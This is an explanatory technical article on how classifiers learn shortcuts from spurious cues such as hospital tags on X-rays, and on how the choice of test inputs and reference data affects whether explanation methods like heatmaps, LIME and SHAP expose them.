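# Choosing and constructing test data so that explanations reveal model weaknesses

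## How a model can score well for the wrong reason

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as diseased or healthy to a chest X-ray, or positive or negative to a film review. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which is data they keep out of training. A high score shows that the model gets the right answer on that kind of data, but not which features of the input it used. Some of those features may be missing, or mean something else, where people later use the model.

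Researchers use explanations to look for such problems. An explanation is any account of what drove a prediction, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of training examples or a language model's stated reasons. Whether an explanation exposes a problem depends heavily on the input. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag will usually look unremarkable. Choosing and constructing test inputs therefore matters as much as choosing an explanation method.

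### Cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of the input that a model could use, such as a tag, a background or a word. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a cue and the label that has no proper connection to the task and may not hold elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such links to two origins. Some exist in the world, where waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photos in a dataset carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort the photos by habitat, a model should use the water and ignore the bird.

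A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spuriously correlated cue. A spurious correlation in the training data does not always produce one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training set. A network trained on these images to name the digit reached 50.34% accuracy on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% for a network with unbiased training data. When the network was trained to name the colour instead, the same correlation barely lowered accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100%). The researchers infer that a network relies on a spurious cue when the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature. A suspicious correlation in a dataset is therefore a reason to test the model, but not proof that the model uses a shortcut.

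A conflicting example is an input whose cue points to one label while the correct label is another, such as a landbird in front of a lake. Nam and colleagues define conflicting examples as the inputs that a rule using only the cue gets wrong, and aligned examples as the ones it gets right. Large pretrained models do not remove the problem. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on image features from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text. They tested it on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. The classifier scored 81.18% overall but 38.71% on its worst group of images.

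### Why a held-out test set shares the problem

Developers normally split their data at random to get a test set, so the test set resembles the training set, including its spurious correlations. If 95% of the diseased X-rays in the pool have a tag, about 95% of the diseased X-rays in each set will have one too.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve both the training set and a random test set: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. Test data from the same source cannot distinguish these rules. The network had learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing on images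 without the link between shape and location. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation data developers use to choose between models often contain the same correlations, so model selection suffers as well.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector trained on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%), so ranking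 images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the held-out set. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

The drop in Indiana does not by itself prove that the detector used the hospital as a cue, since the patients there may differ in other ways. Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence by drawing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two institutions. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the model did better on held-out data than a model trained with equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

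### A worked example with a hospital tag

Suppose a test set holds 500 diseased and 500 healthy X-rays, and a hospital tag appears on 95% of the diseased ones and 5% of the healthy ones. A model ignores the lungs and predicts "diseased" if there is a tag and "healthy" if there is none.

| | Tag present | Tag absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 475 (aligned, model right) | 25 (conflicting, model wrong) | 500 |
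| Healthy | 25 (conflicting, model wrong) | 475 (aligned, model right) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model gets 950 of the 1,000 images right, a score of 95%, but it gets all 50 conflicting examples wrong. At a hospital that uses no tags, it would call every patient healthy.

Overall accuracy here equals 0.95 times the accuracy on aligned examples plus 0.05 times the accuracy on conflicting ones, so a model that fails every conflicting example loses only five points. A second model that uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time, with or without the tag, would score 90% and rank below the first. Real models seldom rely on a single feature. One that combines the lungs with the tag might score 99% on the aligned images and 60% on the conflicting ones, or about 97% overall, which is higher than either.

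An average score can hide evidence of failure that is already in the test set. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from two sources, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It made no errors on the source without cases, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the other source. Those negative images are the conflicting examples for any rule that predicts COVID-19 from the source. Anyone who did not know where each image came from could easily have missed this.

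To fill in such a table, testers need to know which inputs contain the cue. This can be hard, as chest drains show. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They relied partly on automatic drain labels for their own tests. When they looked at five images themselves, they found that three had a drain despite the label "no drain".

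The table also shows that behavioural tests and explanations need different inputs. A behavioural test, which considers only the model's answers, needs inputs where the cue conflicts with the label, because the tag-only model and a perfect radiologist give identical answers on the 950 aligned images. An explanation usually needs inputs where the cue is present, whether or not it conflicts with the label. These are the 500 images in the "tag present" column. A heatmap of any of the 475 tagged X-rays of diseased patients could highlight the tag, even though the model classifies all of them correctly. The model misclassifies all 25 diseased patients without a tag, but their X-rays contain no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

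*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with planted signals, including a hospital tag. To confirm a suspected signal with a heatmap, the paper recommends using inputs that contain the signal and explaining the model's output for the class the signal points to. A behavioural test needs examples in which the signal conflicts with the correct class. If the data contain too few, testers can make more by editing, for instance by pasting a tag onto a healthy X-ray.

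### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME deletes random subsets of the words in a text, or greys out patches of an image, and fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions on the altered inputs. Because it only removes parts of the input, it cannot highlight a word that the text does not contain.

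A concept score measures how sensitive a model's output is to an idea that a person can name. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user defines the concept with example images, such as pictures of stripes. The zebra class then gets a single score, which is the fraction of zebra images for which a small shift of the network's internal state towards "striped" would raise the zebra output. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) used a related method and identified "wiring" (pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads) as one of the top concepts a model relied on to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal.

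Influential training examples are those that most affected a given prediction. Methods for finding them rank training examples by their effect on the model's output or error for one test input. If the top-ranked examples for an X-ray with a tag are mostly other X-rays with tags, the model may be relying on the tag.

A counterfactual example is a copy of an input, changed just enough that the model gives a different answer. A person compares the copy with the original to see which change altered the answer. For the model that relies only on the tag, erasing the tag would be enough to change the answer from "diseased" to "healthy".

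Stated reasoning is a language model's written account of how it reached its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain and read, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) caution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that it may give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

Attention to a cue does not show whether a model relies on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied attention, the internal weights that set how much an image model draws on each patch of a picture. They found a component that concentrated on a corner of the image, where hospitals stamp text, in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. When they switched it off in a diagnostic classifier, 5% of the predictions changed, and changes were no more common on the images where the component had concentrated on the corner. They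 suspect that other components carry the same information, but the result would look the same if the classifier made no use of the text.

### The newsgroup classifier

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to decide whether posts from old internet discussion groups concerned Christianity or atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the score was misleading because the classifier used a shortcut. LIME's explanation of one prediction exposed this by giving weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

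To test the classifier on text without such headers, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, not far above guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise. This version scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer relying on the held-out score would have picked the worse of the two. Both versions were less accurate on the web pages than on the held-out posts, which suggests that the headers were only part of the problem. Even with headers removed, the classifier learned the names of frequent posters.

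People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the version of the model that generalised better when Ribeiro and colleagues showed them explanations from both versions side by side. Each person saw only six documents, and how the researchers chose those documents affected the results.

In real data, one of the two needs can be much easier to meet than the other, as the figures for "Posting" show. The word appeared in 22% of training posts, but only 1% of those belonged to the Christianity class, or roughly one training example in 450. A held-out set with the same proportions would contain almost no such posts for a behavioural test. Posts that merely contained the word were common enough that five posts drawn at random from the whole set would include at least one about 71% of the time.

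## Why an explanation exposes a shortcut on some inputs and not others

LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's shortcut because the post it explained contained the header words. But on real data, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a model has, so nobody can count the ones that explanations miss. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts by training a model to rely on a cue they choose, then check whether explanations point to it.

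In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. This comparison was generous, because the ideal heatmap drew on each method's own scores for the background alone. Against a plain map of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

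Every test image in that experiment had one of the two backgrounds, so an explanation could always highlight the cue. In practice, a tester may have images without the cue and may not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues examined this harder case in their 2022 study.

### Planting a cue and confirming reliance

The three tasks in the 2022 study were sorting hand X-rays into five stages of development (the "bone age" task), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. To plant a cue, the researchers added it to the training images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty X-rays, and then trained a network in the usual way.

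Contaminated data do not guarantee reliance, as the experiment with coloured digits showed, so the researchers also measured it. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class. This fraction is the spurious score:

S(c, j) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, x + c is the same image with cue c added, and j is the class tied to the cue. The researchers called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

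The tag-only model from the worked example would have a spurious score of 1, because adding a tag changes every "healthy" prediction to "diseased". A model that ignores tags would score 0. The mixed model was right on 99% of the aligned images and 60% of the conflicting ones. Assuming that a tag never makes "diseased" less likely, it would score about 0.4 on the tag-free images in that test set, so it would count as neither spurious nor normal. The study therefore compares extremes and is less informative about models that combine a cue with proper evidence.

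### Three comparisons

The researchers could use both kinds of model to explain the same image with and without the cue, and compare the results. They defined three measures.

| Measure | Explanation from | Compared with | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model, image with the cue | An ideal explanation that marks only the cue | The method finds a cue that is in the image |
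| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, image without the cue | The two models look alike, so the shortcut stays hidden |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, image with the cue | The method may point to a cue that the model does not use |

A variant of the false alarm measure, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's explanation with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. For heatmaps, all of these measures use the structural similarity index, a standard score for how alike two images look. Identical images score 1, and the researchers found that unrelated natural images score below 0.005. They count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

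### Results for the tag and the blur

The researchers tested four attribution methods. The gradient method scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the output. SmoothGrad averages these scores over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the scores along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network while discarding negative signals.

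| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

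When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, all four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. But they also highlighted it when the model did not rely on it, as the FAM-GT row shows. In the dog-breed task, the normal model's gradient heatmaps matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71).

Guided Backpropagation had the best K-SSD for the tag, but its two other scores were also the highest, which suggests that its heatmaps depend more on the image than on the model. The 2020 experiments support this. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, and Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed.

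When the image contained the blurred background, K-SSD values still fell to 0.21 or less, so the heatmaps of a model that relied on the blur mostly failed to mark the blurred area. One possible reason is that attribution methods tend to favour sharp edges, which blurring removes. Even a heatmap that did mark the area would show only which part of the image the model relied on, so a tester would still have to guess that the background's sharpness mattered, rather than its colour or contents.

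### What the cause-for-concern values support

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested cannot reliably detect a shortcut when the tester does not know the cue. A high CCM would support this, because by their definition it means that the spurious and normal models produce similar heatmaps for images without the cue. But three of the four methods have a CCM of 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag on the bone-age task, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The same methods score 0.32 to 0.35 on the knee task and 0.39 to 0.42 on the dog task. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the conclusion. Taken at face value, the other three methods' scores suggest that the shortcut did change the heatmaps of tag-free images.

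These low values do not establish that the shortcut was detectable either, because the tables contain no baseline. Two normal models trained from different random weights will also produce somewhat different heatmaps. If their similarity were about 0.37, the CCM could not be used to detect the shortcut. The researchers trained five models for each condition, so they could have made this comparison.

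The scale itself is also doubtful. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues invented an ideal heatmap method that always marks the right area and a useless one that produces only noise. On their simple images of hearts and ovals, the CCM was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise. K-SSD hardly separated them either (1.000 and 0.965). A similarity of 0.4 or 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning across image types, so neither the paper's labels nor an interpretation that uses them against the paper is strong evidence.

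The better argument for the conclusion does not need the CCM. A tester usually has one model and no normal model to compare it with, so they see only one of the two heatmaps. A difference between the heatmaps therefore helps only if the one they see looks wrong by itself, which depends on human judgment.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant judged dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend them, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. These were the median ratings.

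| Explanation shown | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only median rating below the midpoint came from people who had concept scores and knew about the possible cues. Concept scores identify the cue by name, so these participants did not have to recognise it in a picture. Heatmaps had some effect. Without a warning, people who saw them rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the heatmap group's median rating for the spurious model was 3, meaning they were undecided, and it was still 3 when people were warned.

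The earlier study had a similar result with 54 participants. For a model that relied on a spurious background, the median ratings were 2 with gradient heatmaps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said that the spurious model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), relying mainly on its visibly wrong predictions. A model with a shortcut does not make such visible errors as long as its test images are aligned.

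### Information that people do not see

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations lack the necessary information or people fail to notice it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models of each kind, starting from different random weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 spurious and 70 normal models, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models. Guessing would score 0.5.

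The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of model are equally common, a judge who has not seen an explanation is missing exactly one bit of information. The prediction error of the best possible judge, measured in bits, would be

error = 1 − D(explanations from normal models, explanations from spurious models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead. Unlike the similarity measures, accuracy means the same for every kind of explanation, and a useless method is easy to recognise. The invented noise method scored 0.512 and the ideal heatmap method 0.823.

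The table below gives accuracy for real explanation methods on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, where the cue was a small square in the top left corner. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

| Image explained | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue's class, cue present | 0.902 | 0.891 | 0.827 |
| Other class, cue present | 0.916 | 0.887 | 0.831 |
| Cue's class, cue absent | 0.837 | 0.937 | 0.645 |
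| Other class, cue absent | 0.590 | 0.860 | 0.578 |

Heatmap results depended heavily on the choice of image. Images from another class gave 0.916 with the square added, which is near certainty, and 0.590 without it, which is little better than guessing. Images of the cue's own class without the square fell in between, perhaps because a model that relies on the square also uses its absence as evidence. The choice of image mattered far less for influential examples.

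On a second dataset of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified spurious models from heatmaps with 100% accuracy for the square, even when the image came from another class and contained no square. The researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that revealed the shortcut. This can happen if learning an easy cue slightly changes how the network processes every image. A classifier can add up small, consistent shifts across thousands of pixel scores, even when no single region stands out to a person.

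This counters the claim that explanations of cue-free images are uninformative, but it helps a tester little in practice. The classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone who could build such a collection would already suspect the cue, and could instead add it to some images and compute the spurious score. The two groups of models also had different training data, so the classifier may have detected some other effect of the contamination. Both datasets consist of simple computer-generated shapes.

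People cannot see some cues in either the image or the heatmap. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans, even when people cannot see it in those images. Looking at heatmaps one by one will not expose such a shortcut, so they propose computing statistics over many heatmaps.

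### Highlighted cues that the model does not use

More recent experiments have focused on false alarms and used more realistic controls. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks from the first condition used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both test sets.

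The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. In every training condition, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present. When it was absent, the area received about the average. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had trained on imbalanced or balanced watermarks accounted for 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance.

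An edge-detection filter, which does not use any model, produced similar maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, two of the explanation methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the picture and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged.

This supports the false alarm results of 2022 and makes it hard to treat a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut. However, the test was difficult because the networks combined the watermark with proper evidence about the animals, so the methods had to detect a smaller difference than the one between spurious scores of 0.85 and 0.1. The researchers also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a particular class, and that information might have separated the networks better.

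Backgrounds raise a similar difficulty. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six synthetic datasets of German traffic signs, which let them switch the correlation between signs and backgrounds on and off while keeping everything else comparable. Signs appeared in their likely surroundings in three datasets, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and in random surroundings in the other three. The datasets also varied in camera angle.

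For one network trained on frontal views, 65.9% of the positive attribution fell on the sign when the training backgrounds were random, and 63.3% when they were correlated. The other comparisons with this attribution method differed by a similar amount or less, and in one the difference was reversed. Training on signs of only one shape had a larger effect, raising the share on the sign by 3 to 8 percentage points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to recognise the sign's outline, and that this matters less when all signs have the same shape.

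About a third of the attribution fell on the background even when the background carried no information about the sign. The network trained on correlated backgrounds was 99.88% accurate on correlated backgrounds and 99.80% accurate on random ones, so the correlation had little influence on its answers. A small change in the heatmaps was therefore appropriate, but a tester with only that network could not have told how much of its background attribution came from the correlation.

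Two designs from late 2026 vary the strength of the shortcut instead of comparing only the extremes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in each class and training a separate classifier at each level. If an attribution method tracks what the model uses, its scores for the real content should fall along with accuracy on images without the block. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes a coloured patch, a background or an overall tint match the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, and includes a test set in which the cue is random. These designs cover models that rely partly on the shortcut, which the spurious and normal categories leave out.

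### Choosing the input and the class

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues recommend using inputs that contain the cue and explaining the class associated with it. This rule applies to visible cues that the tester already suspects. In the bone-age task, the tester would take an X-ray with a tag and make a heatmap for "pre-puberty", even if the model's top answer is another class. A heatmap for "late puberty" would show the evidence for that answer, which the tag may not affect. For concept scores, the tester has to define the cue as a concept and test it against the same class. Scores for other concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, did not differ detectably between spurious and normal models.

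When the explanation is a ranking of influential training examples, the test input should again contain the cue. A tester can be misled by checking only whether the top-ranked training images belong to the right class, and not whether they contain the cue. The share of top-ranked images from the right class was higher for the spurious models than for the normal ones, so the worse models' rankings looked more sensible.

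In a later experiment, an explanation exposed a shortcut even though the test input lacked the cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A heatmap for one of these mistakes highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square to highlight. The researchers then found the training images whose effect on the network's weights was most similar to that of the test image, and computed which pixels in those training images were responsible for the similarity. The top images were sheep with the red square, and the resulting pixel map highlighted the square.

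The ranking alone would have revealed little here, since all the sheep in the training set seem to have had the square. The map of the training image was the useful step. It worked on a conflicting example, where the absence of the square pointed to the wrong class. Misclassified inputs without the cue are therefore more useful than a rule based on heatmaps would suggest, although the evidence comes from a single planted cue that was large and easy to see.

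If the tester doesn't suspect a particular cue, the rule cannot be used to choose inputs, and finding a shortcut depends on how many inputs the tester can inspect and how common the cue is among them. Automatic methods that propose candidate cues help only partly. Adebayo and colleagues tried one that cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports better results from aggregating heatmaps over meaningful regions of many images, which revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of them. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into separate features, also have limits. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they are most promising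 when the spurious feature is simple, and often find nothing on data unlike the training set.

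## How reference data affects the explanation

An attribution can miss a shortcut even when the input contains the cue, because the scores explain the difference between the model's output on that input and its output on some reference data. If the reference data contain the same cue, the cue does not contribute to the difference and gets no score.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of grading software that awards a student a B+. Comparing the student's work with submissions that got an A− is more useful for explaining the grade than comparing it with all submissions. They also examined a loan model that gave one applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Changing only the reference data, from all applications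 to accepted ones, raised these attributions to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

### The SHAP formula

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the input's features, and the payoff is the model's output.

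In its most common form, the calculation starts with one reference case. It replaces that case's values with the input's values, one feature at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the output. These changes add up to the difference between the two outputs. The size of each change can depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders, and then over all reference cases. As a result,

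sum of scores = f(x) − average of f(r)

where f(x) is the model's output on the input x, and the average is over the reference cases r.

For a linear model, the output is f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each w is a feature's weight. Replacing the reference value rᵢ with xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever the other features are, so the order makes no difference. Averaging over the reference cases gives

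score of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of rᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee state this result for features that are independent of each other. This assumption matters for another version of SHAP, discussed below.

Suppose a hospital tag has a weight of 2 in such a model, and its value is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If 20% of the reference cases have the tag, its score on a tagged X-ray is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If all of them have it, the score is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, although removing the tag would lower the model's output by 2.

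| Reference cases with the tag | Score if the input has the tag | Score if the input has no tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.0 |

Reference data must therefore vary in the suspected cue. In the test set from the first section, the tag appeared on 5% of healthy X-rays and 95% of diseased ones. A tester who explains a diseased patient's tagged X-ray by comparing it with those of healthy patients would get a score of 1.9 for the tag, but only 0.1 if the comparison were with other diseased patients.

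If the tester does not suspect a particular cue, it is sensible to use reference cases from the opposite class, because a cue that correlates with the label will usually differ between the classes. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) recommends this for microscope slides of tumours, using patches from tumour-free slides as the reference. It reports clearer heatmaps with these patches than with blank references or the dataset average, which tends to favour the more common class.

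The last column of the table shows that a missing cue can also get a score. If half of the reference cases have the tag, its absence lowers the output by 1 relative to the average. An explanation can therefore reveal a cue that is not in the input, as long as the reference data contain it.

An average over reference cases can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly show that a SHAP score is the average of scores from comparisons with single reference cases, so positive and negative values can cancel out. In a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the single comparisons. They recommend checking the spread of the scores before relying on the average.

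### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by filling in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Merrick and Taly show the effect of this choice with a model that recommends applicants for a job as a mover. In their example, 50% of applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. The model recommends every man and no woman, so it ignores lifting ability.

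For a man who is good at lifting, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two features. Filling in the unknown features from the reference data, regardless of the known ones, attributes all 0.1 to sex. Lundberg and Lee's definition attributes 0.05 to each feature, because everyone in these data who is good at lifting is a man.

This is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. A tag that correlates with disease could get a score even if the model ignored it, and the explanation would make a spurious correlation look like a shortcut. Merrick and Taly prove that the reference-based version always gives a zero score to a feature that has no effect on the model's output.

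But to compute the scores for the male applicant, the reference-based version needs the model's output for a woman who is good at lifting, although the data contain no such person. With images, it may combine parts of two patients' X-rays. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that such combinations may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and suspect that this distorts the scores. The model's output for an odd combination may be a poor guide to how it handles real inputs.

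Artificial reference cases can also dominate an explanation. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction about one person's income using reference cases in which each feature's value was drawn evenly from its whole range. Capital gains then had a score of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the reference cases were real people. The person, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset, had no capital gains, but nearly all the artificial cases had some.

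### Blank baselines

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from a blank reference called a baseline, typically a black picture for images. On the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, it adds up how sensitive the output F is to each feature:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x′). For a linear model the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the SHAP score with a single reference case.

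Because of the first factor, a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, so a black baseline hides black pixels however much the model relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photo of a killer whale, where the heatmap leaves out the black parts of the animal. On an X-ray, the heatmap could highlight the white letters of a tag but would miss a black box covering the patient's name.

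A baseline of any other single colour also fails to highlight pixels of that colour. The article considers several alternatives, including random noise and a blurred copy of the image. A blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, so it would probably give little weight to a background that was already blurred, like the planted cue in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Averaging over many baselines reduces the problem, but the tester still has to choose which ones to include.

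Zero can also be a meaningful value. The article gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zeros would give it no importance in explaining why the model rates the patient as high risk.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every word is represented by zeros. Real words don't normally have this representation, so the method doesn't overlook a word because it matches the baseline. In a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the method showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards a yes-or-no answer.

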